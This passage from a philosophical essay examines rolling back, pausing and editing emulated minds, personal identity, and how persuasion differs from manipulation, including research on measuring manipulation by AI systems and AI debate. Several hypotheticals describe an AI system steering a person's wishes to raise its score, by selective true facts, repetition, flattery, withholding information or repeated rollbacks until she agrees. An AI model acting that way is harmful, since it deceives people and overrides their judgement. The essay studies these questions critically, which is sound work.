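Sandberg also worries that early brain scans could produce damaged emulations. He thinks researchers would have a duty to look after these and might not be allowed to switch them off. He is unsure whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version. A hospital that froze its most difficult patients until medicine improved would face the same doubt, because it might be doing so for their sake or to avoid looking after them.

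### How a snapshot changes what someone wants

In January a system copies Ruth's state into a file, and she carries on with her life. By August she has begun to want the village, taken up Portuguese, made up with her brother after a quarrel, and promised to look after a friend's dog in September. An operator then stops the running program, loads the January file in its place and starts it. As far as the Ruth who wakes can tell, it was January a moment ago.

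The rollback removes her wish about the village along with the experiences that produced it. Nobody has edited any of her preferences, and the operator needn't know that she ever thought about the village. She also loses her Portuguese, the promise and the reconciliation with her brother. He remembers it, but as far as she knows they aren't speaking. All her earlier preferences return, including any she had sensibly given up.

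The operator also has to decide whether to keep the August state. If he saves it before loading the January file, he pauses August Ruth and could start her again the next morning. If he overwrites it, he deletes her permanently. "Rollback" can mean either. Under the rule that a stored state counts when no later one is running, the saved August Ruth still counts, and so does her wish for the village, which would give a system designed to raise its score a reason to delete her.

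The operator could even start August Ruth while January Ruth is still running, and both would then have a claim to the same flat. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of Sandberg's paper, lists among its open questions what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running.

### Losing five months or ten years

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks how such a loss compares with death. He imagines two neighbours, Shriya and Alaleh, conscious AI persons with ordinary human emotions who each pay for an expensive backup once a year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup, and says it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. Alaleh tells her what she has missed, and Shriya has to retake her knitting course.

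That hardly seems like a death. But suppose Shriya couldn't afford a backup for ten years, and at thirty-five she is restored as she was at twenty-five. Or suppose her last backup dates from when she was five, and the child who wakes will probably grow into someone quite different. Schwitzgebel suggests that death may be a matter of degree. Sandberg similarly spoke of "partial deaths", in which an emulation loses only its memories since the last backup.

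Shriya loses about 1% of her thirty-five years in the original case, 29% in the second and 86% in the third. These percentages are only a rough guide to what she has lost. Five months in which someone has a child may matter more to her than five years of commuting, and a rollback that erases those months also takes away her love for the child, around whom she has rearranged her life.

Whether she survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers describes the main families of theory. Under psychological theories, she survives only if there is the right sort of continuity between mental states, such as memory. Under biological theories, a brain or an organism must survive. Under closest-continuer theories, she survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, subject to various conditions.

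A psychological theory seems to allow that a person can survive being restored from a backup, but the time between the backup and the accident raises a difficulty. The new Shriya remembers what Shriya knew in March, so she continues the March Shriya, but she has inherited nothing from the woman who jumped out of the aeroplane in August. If a person survives only when later states grow out of hers, the woman who jumped has no successor. That condition may be too strict, since some sedatives leave a patient with no memory of chatting to a nurse before an operation, and nobody thinks that the person who chatted has died. A biological theorist can explain this because the patient has had the same living brain all along, but that explanation doesn't help with Shriya, who never had a living brain. A theorist who insisted on the same physical body would say that the accident killed her, however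 recent her backup.

On closest-continuer theories, the new Shriya is Shriya, because no better candidate is left. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on what else exists. Rollback makes this problem worse. If the operator saves August Ruth's state, it is a far better match for her than January Ruth. If he deletes it, January Ruth may become the closest match, and August Ruth would then survive as January Ruth because he deleted her state.

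Derek Parfit's answer was that what matters is psychological connection, not identity, and that one person can be connected in this way to two successors. Michael Cerullo, quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, likewise thinks that a person can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. On a view like this, a rollback with deletion cuts off one branch and loses whatever was on it. This fits our different reactions to five months and ten years better than the alternatives do, though Chalmers finds it counterintuitive that survival should come in degrees.

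Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological view, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, 38% leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death. Chalmers has no settled view. Anyone who orders a rollback on the basis of one theory is therefore doing something that many informed people would regard as killing.

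Shriya's legal position is uncertain in the same way. In Schwitzgebel's story she keeps her possessions, but he imagines that she committed crimes in July that she can't remember. She could argue that if someone had installed the March backup in a second body straight away, nobody would have blamed that second Shriya for what the first did in July. Her own case differs only in that the backup was installed later. If this argument works, though, the woman who died in August was somebody else, and it is harder to see why the restored Shriya should get that woman's house. A reader of the essay replied that letting the restored Shriya off would encourage people to commit crimes and then revert to a backup. That is a good reason to punish her, but it would apply whether or not she is the same person.

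### Rollback for somebody else's benefit

Shriya was restored for her own sake, but in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that rolls back an emulation called Emma for the company's benefit. Emma works badly when she is tired or has been running for too long, so OpenMind keeps returning her to more productive states. For bureaucratic tasks, it finds she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. It also erases her memory after choices it dislikes, and sometimes after choices it likes, so that she has no opportunity to form subversive plans.

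Bradley and Saad think that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure, and they distinguish this from deleting copies entirely, which nobody survives. On a theory of partial death, each of Emma's rollbacks might take only a day from her, a loss that looks trivial when measured alone. But 10,000 such days add up to 27 years in which she never learns anything, makes a friend or gets to the end of a week.

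Emma doesn't complain either, since as far as she knows she has just come back from holiday. The rollback removes her memory of any earlier objection, along with everything else since the holiday. With editing, one can at least compare the person's present wishes with those she remembers. A rolled-back person remembers no other wishes, and has to learn from other people or the calendar that anything happened.

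### The person who modifies their own mind

Emma's makers shouldn't have the power to roll her back, but it is less clear that nobody should ever have it. In Tamsin Leake's work of utopian fiction *everything is okay*, an aligned superintelligence called Elua looks after people. In the comments, a reader asked about people who modify their own minds into insanity and suffer terribly. The reader thought consent made little sense in such a case, and proposed an arrangement that each person could set up beforehand.

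You would choose the people you trust most, such as your partner, your mother and your best friend. They could return you to a snapshot from before the modification, even if you had gone insane and objected, but only if they all agreed. Optionally, someone would temporarily revive the old snapshot and let it make the final decision, on the grounds that you know yourself best.

Leake's first worry was that you would go on suffering if the three friends didn't agree. The reader accepted this and suggested requiring only two votes out of three. Suppose each friend has a 90% chance of recognising that you need rescuing, and a 20% chance of wrongly thinking so when you are merely strange to them, and that they judge independently. Requiring all three votes would leave you suffering in 27% of the cases where you need rescue, and requiring two would reduce this to about 3%. But the chance of a wrongful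 reversal would rise from under 1% to about 10%. Real friends also wouldn't judge independently, since they all loved the old you and would like to have you back.

Leake also objected that your past self is still one third party among others, though a very close one, and the reader agreed. The snapshot has your memories up to a certain day, but it hasn't lived through what you have since. It also has a personal stake in the decision that the friends do not, because it gets your life if it decides to reverse you and is switched off again if it decides to leave you alone. Promising to let the snapshot go on living whatever it decides would remove that incentive, but your partner might then have to deal with two of you.

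Bostrom and Shulman list a similar procedure among possible safeguards, in which saved earlier versions of a person would see the effects of later mental modifications and then approve or veto them. They are concerned with a different kind of mistake, where someone adopts new motives that make him unwilling to give them up. He may be perfectly happy. Leake's objection is stronger in his case because his past self can't point to any suffering, and the two versions of him disagree only about how to live.

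Leake also asked why anyone would need the friends, since you could give Elua the same instruction, "please take me out of there if X". The reader answered that X may be something you couldn't foresee, so you need somebody's judgement rather than a rule, although a good enough Elua could supply that too. The reader added that there may be no Elua, or only an "almost Elua" that you don't fully trust. The reader generally distrusted centralised systems with enormous power, and so preferred friends. Leake shared the distrust but thought that a correctly aligned superintelligence would at least know how it might fail and tell people.

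*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulated minds depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics, and that competing institutions are more likely to protect them than a single central one. Someone suffering under a mistaken or corrupt guardian could then seek help from another institution, provided they are still able to ask for it.

Leake wanted to limit how badly things may go, saying "sorry, you can't go to sufficiently bad hell". The reader asked whether this meant banning some modifications, since some might be so alien that nobody could predict their effects without running the modified mind, much as nobody can tell in general whether a program will halt without running it. Leake preferred to let people try things and, when somebody seemed to be suffering too much, to roll them back, terminate them, or do whatever else was ethically viable and closest to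 what they would want. Leake thought banning modifications in advance would make sense only if people were spending too much of their time in accidental misery. The reader still preferred serious modifications to be gradual and to take effort, so that people could see where they were heading, and thought a community might forbid some altogether.

Leake then gave the real example of a friend who took LSD and had a very bad time for the rest of the day. The friend is now glad to have been able to try it, but Leake thinks the friend would have strongly disagreed that day. The later verdict has the advantage that the friend was calm and remembered both states, but someone who is no longer in pain may also find it easy to be generous about it.

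Suppose Elua had rolled the friend back in the third hour. The friend would have had no memory of the trip and would never have become glad of it, so the only evidence that the rollback wasn't needed would never have existed. A pause at that point wouldn't have helped either. The friend needed the drug to wear off, and a pause would have stopped that too, so the friend would have resumed just as frightened.

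Leake's piece ∀V sets out wider rules for making new people, which allow only copies of existing people and no children. Leake suggested that couples who badly want a family could merge copies of their minds into one. The merged mind would state its preferences in advance and then modify itself, with its own consent, until it was reasonably childlike. If the resulting child were miserable, the mind that consented would no longer exist unless somebody had kept a snapshot.

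### A stricter rule

The fictional Instrument in LoadBear's FAQ is stricter than Leake. It notes that returning a LoadBear to his initial state would undo him as if he had never run, and concludes that rolling him back to any earlier state is much the same as killing the active copy. It therefore requires his prior consent to every rollback. He must be mentally competent when he gives it, so an owner can't get him drunk and hold him to what he then agrees to. The argument overgeneralizes, because losing everything since his first day as an emulation is very different from losing an afternoon.

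The rule also has an odd effect when LoadBear is suffering, confused and unable to consent. Nobody may restore him unless he agreed to it while he was well, as people do in advance directives. Yet the Instrument lets an owner edit him without his consent if a recognised third party verifies that editing is the least bad option. The third party could therefore authorise experimental changes to his mind but couldn't authorise restoring a backup from that morning, which would bring him back exactly as he was.

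The rule makes more sense given who would order the rollback. LoadBear's owner completely controls the computer and wants work out of him, so the owner, like Emma's makers, is tempted to reset him whenever he becomes tired or difficult. A partner and a mother are less likely to gain from a more productive LoadBear. It seems reasonable to demand more proof of consent from people who profit from the reversal, and the exception for third parties could then cover rollback as well as editing.

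### A man in terror and a woman who wants her village

Idris is an emulation who makes a backup at breakfast, then edits his own mind to cure his shyness. By noon he is in constant terror and can't follow a simple question. Pausing him stops the terror at once, deletes nothing, and doesn't require anyone to decide which version of him has the right to speak. The case for pausing him is at least as good as the case for sedating the delirious man with the breathing tube. But Idris will still be in terror when he resumes, so the pause only gives other people time to think, and somebody must be responsible for ending it.

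If Idris is rolled back, he loses a morning. Anyone who thinks death comes in degrees would consider this closer to forgetting than to dying, and Idris would probably not mind. If his last backup were ten years old, it would be better to keep him paused and look for a cure, because a rollback would erase a third of his life to remove a few hours of damage. Either way, someone has to tell the restored Idris what happened, because he wakes up as shy as he was at breakfast, with the same plan for curing his shyness.

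Whether to keep a record of him as he was at noon is a harder question. Keeping it preserves the chance of a cure, but anyone could run the file, by accident or out of malice, and he would be in agony again. Deleting it seems right if he would lose only a morning. If his last backup were ten years old, deleting the record would be much closer to killing a patient because he was ill.

Ruth is lucid, in no danger, and wants something she can't have. She might ask for a pause if the water company planned to drain the valley in twenty years, because the pause would get her to the village. Without such a plan, a pause would improve only the system's score.

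A rollback to January removes her wish only until she finds the photographs. The system would then have to hide them or roll her back again every spring. If it kept rolling her back, she would relive the same few months while her sister grew old, losing only a little each time. She can understand the question, so somebody could ask her whether she wants this, and if she refuses, there is no emergency to justify overruling her.

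Ruth might also be lucid and in despair. Schwitzgebel imagines the restored Shriya falling into unrelenting depression and ending her life in the hope that a third Shriya, installed from a backup made before the depression, will do better. He asks whether this is suicide. Someone in this position is asking for her own rollback, so no friend has to impose it. But depression can distort her view of what her recent months were worth, so the people who love her would have reason to try treatment first, and to save her present state before doing as she asks.

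Idris's experiment could also have left him blissfully happy but still unable to follow a question. Leake's limit on suffering would then give no reason to intervene. Before the experiment, Idris wanted to talk to people at parties, and he would probably have been horrified to see himself smiling at a wall. Afterward, he would have no complaints. If his partner, mother and best friend had to vote on whether to restore his earlier state, they could reasonably split two to one.

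## Persuasion, and how it differs from manipulation and the other means

Idris's friends had to decide for him because he couldn't follow a question, but Ruth can, so the system could simply talk to her. Suppose it tells her that three of her old neighbours live in a town nearby and have lunch together on Thursdays. She can ring one of them to check. She can decide that this matters a great deal, or that she misses the river and not the people. She can explain this to the system, which may then correct a misunderstanding about her, or she can change the subject.

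Persuasion is usually treated as special because someone who offers Ruth a reason leaves her free to weigh it, answer it and reject it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, review research on persuasion by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They define rational persuasion as influencing someone openly by reason, evidence and sound argument. A person who changes her mind this way understands why and can endorse the result. A surgeon who edits Ruth's wish gives her nothing to weigh and no chance to tell him that he has picked the wrong wish.

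### Framing, repetition, flattery and true facts

A good deal of persuasion doesn't fit this description, even when every sentence is true. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if he says that 10% die. The two figures are equivalent, so a patient who would accept after hearing one and refuse after the other isn't responding to the risk. Defenders of such framing point out that the surgeon has to mention one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares him to a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and uses this as an opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. He would have bumped into someone anyway, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival on purpose.

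Repetition works too. Jones and Bergen cite research suggesting that people find a claim more believable just because they have come across it before. If the system mentions the Thursday lunches every morning for a month, Ruth may be keener to move by the fourth week, though she has no more reason to than in the first. The system could also flatter her by telling her how good she has always been at starting again. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had advisers argue with people about reasoning questions and found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success.

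Selecting true facts is harder to resist. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The system might similarly tell Ruth that the village cottages were damp, that the school was about to close, and that half the families weren't on speaking terms. She could check each statement and find it correct, and she could weigh it, answer it or reject it. But the system would have selected the statements before she heard them, so she couldn't do the same with what it left out, such as how happy she was there.

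However, an influence can be acceptable without being an argument. Few people would call it manipulation to show a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung, even if the smoker learns nothing new from it, or to wear a suit to an interview, even though the suit is hardly any evidence of what the candidate is usually like.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning seems to leave some cases out. Subliminal advertising would clearly fit the definition if it worked as well as people imagine. But suppose a mother makes her son feel guilty by telling him not to worry about her, because she is used to eating Christmas dinner alone. This is manipulation, but it doesn't bypass his reasoning, since he spends the next week thinking about what she said. A broader definition that included every non-rational influence would cover her remark,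 but it would also count wearing a suit to a job interview as manipulation.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short by dwelling on something of little relevance, as Ruth's does when the system keeps talking about damp. The account also fits Iago, who drives Othello into unjustified jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this "trickery" view as the most influential account, but rejects it.

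Defenders of the trickery view disagree about whose standards decide what is faulty. Noggle uses the manipulator's own standards, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls his account influencer-centred. On this view, someone who terrifies people about their tap water because he sincerely but wrongly believes it is dangerous isn't manipulating them. Others prefer an objective standard, and would say that he is. Neither version accounts for a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, because he doesn't trick them or give them any false beliefs.

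Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. In an early study of informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he takes the drug to stay on good terms, because refusing would be awkward and difficult, though not overwhelmingly so. The counterexample here is Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers both cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle's later answer is that both work by inducing mistakes, because people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. That is true of some parents who buy the phone, but others may sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the money, and their son has still nagged them into it.

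Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition explains why people who discover the manipulation tend to feel played. But the son knows what his mother is doing. Carroll and colleagues defend the requirement of covertness by reclassifying cases like his. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if he knows about it but doesn't assent. Neither word fits the son, because he doesn't assent to feeling guilty and his mother hasn't forced him to come home.

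Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, deny that manipulation must be hidden. They think it is enough to undermine someone's ability to choose in ways that advance her goals, for instance by preying on her emotions or biases. Casinos do this covertly when they leave clocks out of their gaming rooms. But Benn and Lazar point out that many of our weaknesses are just as decisive when we know about them. A gambler may know why the room has no clock and still stay until four in the morning.

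If they are right, openness isn't enough to protect Ruth. The system could tell her that it brings up her neighbours at six o'clock because that is when she feels loneliest, and the tactic might work just as well. Benn and Lazar still treat concealment as a further fault. An advertiser who tailors a message to each customer relies on customers not comparing what they were shown, since a customer might resist if she knew somebody else had seen a quite different pitch for the same product.

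Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, agrees that manipulation is sometimes overt. He defines manipulation in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) as aiming at some goal and choosing means for a purpose other than revealing reasons to the person. This definition fits a machine that tries out many messages and keeps the ones that work, because even though a message may contain an excellent reason, that isn't why the machine kept it. But the interview suit seems to count as manipulation again, because the candidate didn't choose it to reveal reasons. One could accept this and say that some manipulation is harmless. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further, holding that manipulation has no strict definition and isn't even typically bad.

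### What one would have to measure

Finding out whether an AI system manipulates people requires something to measure. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation that no designer intended along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people if changing them raises its reward in training. One way to look for such an incentive is to draw a causal diagram with nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world, and the reward. If a path runs from a decision through Ruth's wishes to the reward, the system has an incentive to control her wishes. A system that maximises the share of satisfied people has this incentive. Real cases are harder because the investigator has to decide whether Ruth's belief about her neighbours and her wish to join them are separate nodes. The training text matters too, because a language model can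 learn manipulative habits by imitating it.

A system may have an incentive without acting on it, so Carroll and colleagues add intent, meaning that the system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect some objective. On one definition they report, a system intends an action if it took the action when it could have done something else and expected no alternative to do better. Applying this definition requires access to the system's model of the world, which is rarely recorded in a form people can read. Another approach is to change the circumstances and observe how the system responds. If Ruth stops responding to talk of her neighbours, and the system moves on to her loneliness and then to her rent, it seems to have a plan.

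A definition of manipulation could also leave out intent. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* considers an algorithm that has no intentions and whose makers never meant to manipulate anyone. It suggests asking only whether the influence makes people's attitudes fall short of some ideal. Carroll and colleagues see a risk in dropping intent, because a system that acted manipulatively once while trying random actions would count as a manipulator.

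Measuring covertness means finding out how much people know about the influence on them. Asking them is unreliable, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes, and they may misunderstand the system. Its designers often don't fully understand it either. It is also unclear which facts Ruth needs to know. She may know that she is talking to a machine without knowing how anyone trained it or why it chose a particular sentence.

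Judging whether a change is harmful requires comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Ruth's original preferences are a poor baseline, because then every change would count as harm, including one that came from reading the news. Some researchers therefore estimate how a person's preferences would have shifted without the system. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that this ignores whether the person welcomes the shift. One of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them, so a system that brought this about would be helpful even if the change was unlikely to happen without it. They want systems to learn which changes people would welcome, and by what means, and to ask before showing people anything likely to change their preferences. They admit that a system could get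 round this by changing those higher-order preferences first. The system would then be using conversation to make the kind of change that Zinke's editor makes by surgery.

### Would the opposite have worked as well?

A simpler test, based only on results, is whether the same speaker would have persuaded the listener equally well of the opposite. If the surgeon could have talked his patient out of the operation just as easily by quoting the deaths, the patient's agreement is no sign that the operation is wise.

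A more persuasive adviser can be a worse guide to the truth. Suppose an adviser argues for true and false claims equally often, and convinces her listeners with probability *t* when the claim is true and *f* when it is false. When she convinces you, the odds that the claim is true are *t* to *f*. If she convinces people of 40% of the truths and 10% of the falsehoods, the odds are four to one, so the people she convinces are right 80% of the time. An adviser with rates of 95% and 90% is far more persuasive, but the people she convinces are right only 51% of the time.

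Framing, repetition and flattery usually fail the test because people can use them to promote almost any conclusion. Selecting true facts fails it whenever there are enough facts on both sides. Jones, Wong and colleagues ran something close to the test by having chatbots argue for either the right or the wrong answer to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Earlier studies had found that arguing for the truth helps, but their study found only limited evidence of this, and only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

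Hearing from an opposing speaker can help people reach accurate answers. Jones and Bergen describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which people answered questions about short stories they hadn't read. They were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two language models that had read the stories. When a single model advised people and argued for a wrong answer, more capable models led them into more errors. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose judging a debate design by whether the most persuasive answer is also accurate, which applies the same test to a procedure instead of a speaker. They note that debaters still have incentives to confuse the judge, or to stall to avoid losing.

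The test can be too harsh. A class that trusts its physics teacher would copy down a wrong formula as readily as a right one, but she isn't manipulating anyone when she writes the right one on the board. To clear her, we have to ask what she would have been willing to say, as well as what the class would have believed. The test can also be too lenient. A vain novelist is easy to persuade that his book is brilliant and hard to persuade that it is dull. If the book is brilliant, his flatterer passes the test, because the novelist believes the truth more readily than the falsehood. We would have to watch the flatterer praise several bad novels to see that the difference came from vanity.

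Preferences cause a more basic difficulty, because there may be no right answer to compare them with. A friend might be able to talk Ruth into wanting to live in either of two pleasant towns without doing anything wrong in either case. One can still test the beliefs behind her new wish, such as whether her neighbours really live there. This would expose lies and a good deal of selective reporting, but not a system that told her nothing false or misleading and still got her to care more about company and less about the river. If Forrester is right that some desires are more fitting than others, one could also ask whether the persuasion leads her towards what is worth wanting, but whoever runs the test would then have to decide what is worth wanting for Ruth.

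The speaker's own belief is another possible substitute for the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), language models debated subjective questions on which their views had already been measured. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. The paper leaves open whether this will hold for much more capable systems. Even if it does, a sincere adviser can be wrong about what would suit Ruth.

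People also have trouble learning which advisers to ignore when nobody can tell them the right answer. When Jones, Wong and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each conversation, the participants later trusted assistants with a good record 67% of the time and those with a bad record 21% of the time. Without the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants trusted the bad advisers slightly more. Nobody can show Ruth the correct answer about where to want to live. She could move and see whether she likes it, but by then the adviser may have changed what she likes.

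### The four means compared

The table assumes that the persuasion is rational, that modification leaves memory alone, and that a pause eventually ends.

| | Persuasion | Modification | Pausing | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work through her judgement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can she refuse while it happens? | Yes, she can argue or walk away | Rarely, unless it is slow and she is awake | No | No |
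| Does she remember it? | She remembers the conversation, though perhaps not what moved her | She may remember her old wish, but not a reason for losing it | She remembers everything up to the pause | No, and she also forgets everything since the snapshot |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, by arguing back | Only by another precise edit, or by a rollback | Yes, but nobody can give back the missed years | Only if somebody saved the later state |
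| Does anyone remain who can complain? | Yes, though she may now approve | Yes, but she may no longer want to | Nobody during the pause; she can afterwards | Her earlier self, if somebody tells her |

Persuasion isn't the best in every row. A pause is easier to undo, because the operator can restart Ruth with her wishes intact, whereas nobody can make her unhear an argument. Persuasion is also no better than editing at preserving a person's wish to complain. A woman who has come round to her flat is content with it, whether a friend persuaded her or a surgeon changed her wishes. The main difference is that the friend had to deal with her objections while she still held them.

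### A persuader that predicts every response

Suppose the system can predict exactly how Ruth will respond to anything it says. It searches through possible conversations and picks one that ends with her wanting her flat. Every sentence in it is true. She raises two objections, hears good answers to both, and changes her mind. Has the system persuaded her, or has it used speech to edit her?

One can argue that there is no real difference. If each of 10,000 possible conversations independently has a one in a thousand chance of convincing Ruth, the chance that none of them would work is less than 1 in 20,000. She can refuse in the sense that she would do so in thousands of those conversations, but the system won't have any of those with her.

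Now suppose that Ruth is an emulation, and that the system can't predict her responses but can roll her back. Each time she refuses, it returns her to the moment before the conversation and tries something else. She agrees on the six-hundredth attempt. In that last conversation she weighed true statements and accepted them, as a rational person should. But the system had disregarded her 599 earlier refusals, and hardly anyone would say that she was free to reject the proposal. A system that predicts her refusals gets the same result without the rollbacks, so it is hard to see why her freedom to refuse would be worth more in that case.

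The system also fails the test of the opposite, at least if it could have found another conversation that made her long for the village more than ever. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as causal levers, and that a bad reason may serve him better than a good one. A perfect predictor would choose good reasons only when they worked best. If it changed all of her wishes this way, one after another, it would approach what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls global manipulation, the reprogramming of most of a person's mental states. Philosophers usually imagine this as the work of neurosurgeons or brainwashers.

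A person can be predictable and still make up her own mind. If Ruth's kitchen is on fire, anybody can predict that she will leave once somebody tells her, and that shows she is sane. A good teacher predicts which explanation a pupil will understand and chooses it for that reason. What matters is why the prediction comes true. When the system tells Ruth about the lunches, she changes her mind because she cares about her neighbours, but a surgeon could make her love the flat even if nothing she cared about counted in its favour.

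A wish based on reasons also continues to depend on them. If Ruth moves for the lunches and they stop, she can reconsider. She can also repeat the argument to her sister, who may notice a flaw in it. An edited wish comes with no argument for her sister to examine, and bad news about the flat might not change it.

Each argument is partly right. The second shows that persuasion, unlike an edit, leaves Ruth with something she can examine later, however well the system predicts her. But it doesn't show that the system treated her well. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher of manipulation, holds that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to respond to reasons rather than switching it off. On his view, even if the system is doing something quite different from surgery, it could still be using Ruth's own judgement against her.

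The first argument is strongest when the system chooses its words purely for their effect. A system could instead use the same predictions to work out what Ruth would want to know and how to explain it clearly, and then accept whatever she concluded. The two systems might produce the same conversation, so that neither Ruth nor anyone reading a transcript could tell them apart, but they would have acted differently if the facts had favoured a different conclusion. Suppose that the village church tower still rises out of the reservoir in dry summers, and that both systems predict Ruth will never settle in her flat once she hears this. The system that chooses its words for their effect will keep this from her, while the other will tell her because she would want to know.

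## Autonomy and whether a changed preference is the person's own

Suppose the system does not mention the church tower, and Ruth comes to want her flat. She can say why she wants it, and she is relieved to have stopped pining. The system may have wronged her by this omission. Another question is whether the new wish is her own, so that she governs herself when she acts on it.

Nobody makes their preferences from nothing, so it isn't enough to ask whether Ruth made the wish herself. Her love of the village came from parents and neighbours she didn't choose. A theory of autonomy has to separate influences that undermine self-government from those that merely give a person preferences to govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but no agreement about why. This is personal autonomy, which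 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from moral autonomy, Kant's capacity to give oneself the moral law, so someone can run her own life even if she does it badly.

### Endorsement by a higher-order preference

Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on that craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it, even though the craving is in his own head. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. According to a summary from Pomona College, Frankfurt's idea is that a person's will is free when her first-order and second-order desires agree. On this hierarchical account, Ruth's wish for the flat is her own if she wants it to guide what she does.

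The account explains well how a person can have a desire and still feel that it is not their own. Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. Under this definition, a woman who has never reflected on her love of gardening can still be autonomous, as long as she could do so.

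Gary Watson objected that a higher-order preference is just one more preference. If Ruth's wish for the flat needs backing before it counts as hers, the wish that backs it should need backing too. Either this goes on for ever, or it stops at a wish that nothing backs. Frankfurt replied that a person can stop without being arbitrary, just as someone can stop checking a sum once they get the same answer again and see no reason to continue. This answers the worry about an infinite series, but it doesn't explain why having no reservations about a desire should make it Ruth's own.

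Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman who was brought up to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wishes. On the hierarchical account, her wish to be obedient is more truly hers because it is the higher-order wish, yet most people would think the rebellious wish is more truly hers. Colburn thinks we distrust the higher-order wish because we suspect that somebody brainwashed her into it.

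The editor Zinke describes, who deliberately changes a person's highest preference first, would leave that person's preferences in perfect harmony. Frankfurt accepted that preferences changed this way could be the person's own. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, he wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way", provided that the desire fits reasonably well with the rest of his mind. Dworkin disagreed, because he also required "procedural independence", which means that nothing such as hypnosis or subliminal influence has subverted the person's capacity to reflect. He admitted he had no general account of which influences subvert reflection and which improve it.

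Other philosophers focus on what a person can do with her preferences now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which an autonomous person's motives respond to the reasons there are, and others on which she can at least revise her motives by her own reasoning. Both explain what is wrong with indoctrination that leaves its victims unable to question anything. But someone could carefully change a single preference and leave the person's ability to reason intact.

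### How the preference arose

1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) retells Alfred Mele's best-known case. A professor fails to convince a student called Beth to spend all her time studying, so he has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her into caring more about her studies and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays at home. In Mele's original, the manipulators give Beth the values of a hard-working colleague. The two women then have matching values, which the colleague developed over years and Beth acquired overnight. If only the colleague governs herself, the difference must come from how they acquired their values.

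Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, uses a harsher example, in which an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. He gives conditions that together excuse a person from responsibility for an act. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do it, and she was responsible for having those values. Manipulators then transformed her values suddenly, radically and without her consent, so that the act attracted her. Finally, either she can't bring herself to do anything else, or whatever could lead her to do otherwise is also the manipulators' work. Mele's theory here concerns moral responsibility, but his earlier work applied similar ideas to autonomy.

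The conditions rule out a certain kind of history. Mele doesn't also require a person to have a history of some particular kind, because of imaginary beings who have none. Athena comes into existence by magic, with a full set of beliefs and values that she can shed whenever she likes. A "minuteling" is a cloned body that grows up unconscious, receives a copy of a normal person's psychology, and lives for one minute. Mele isn't sure that Athena is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she could own her values from the first moment. He takes no view on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides.

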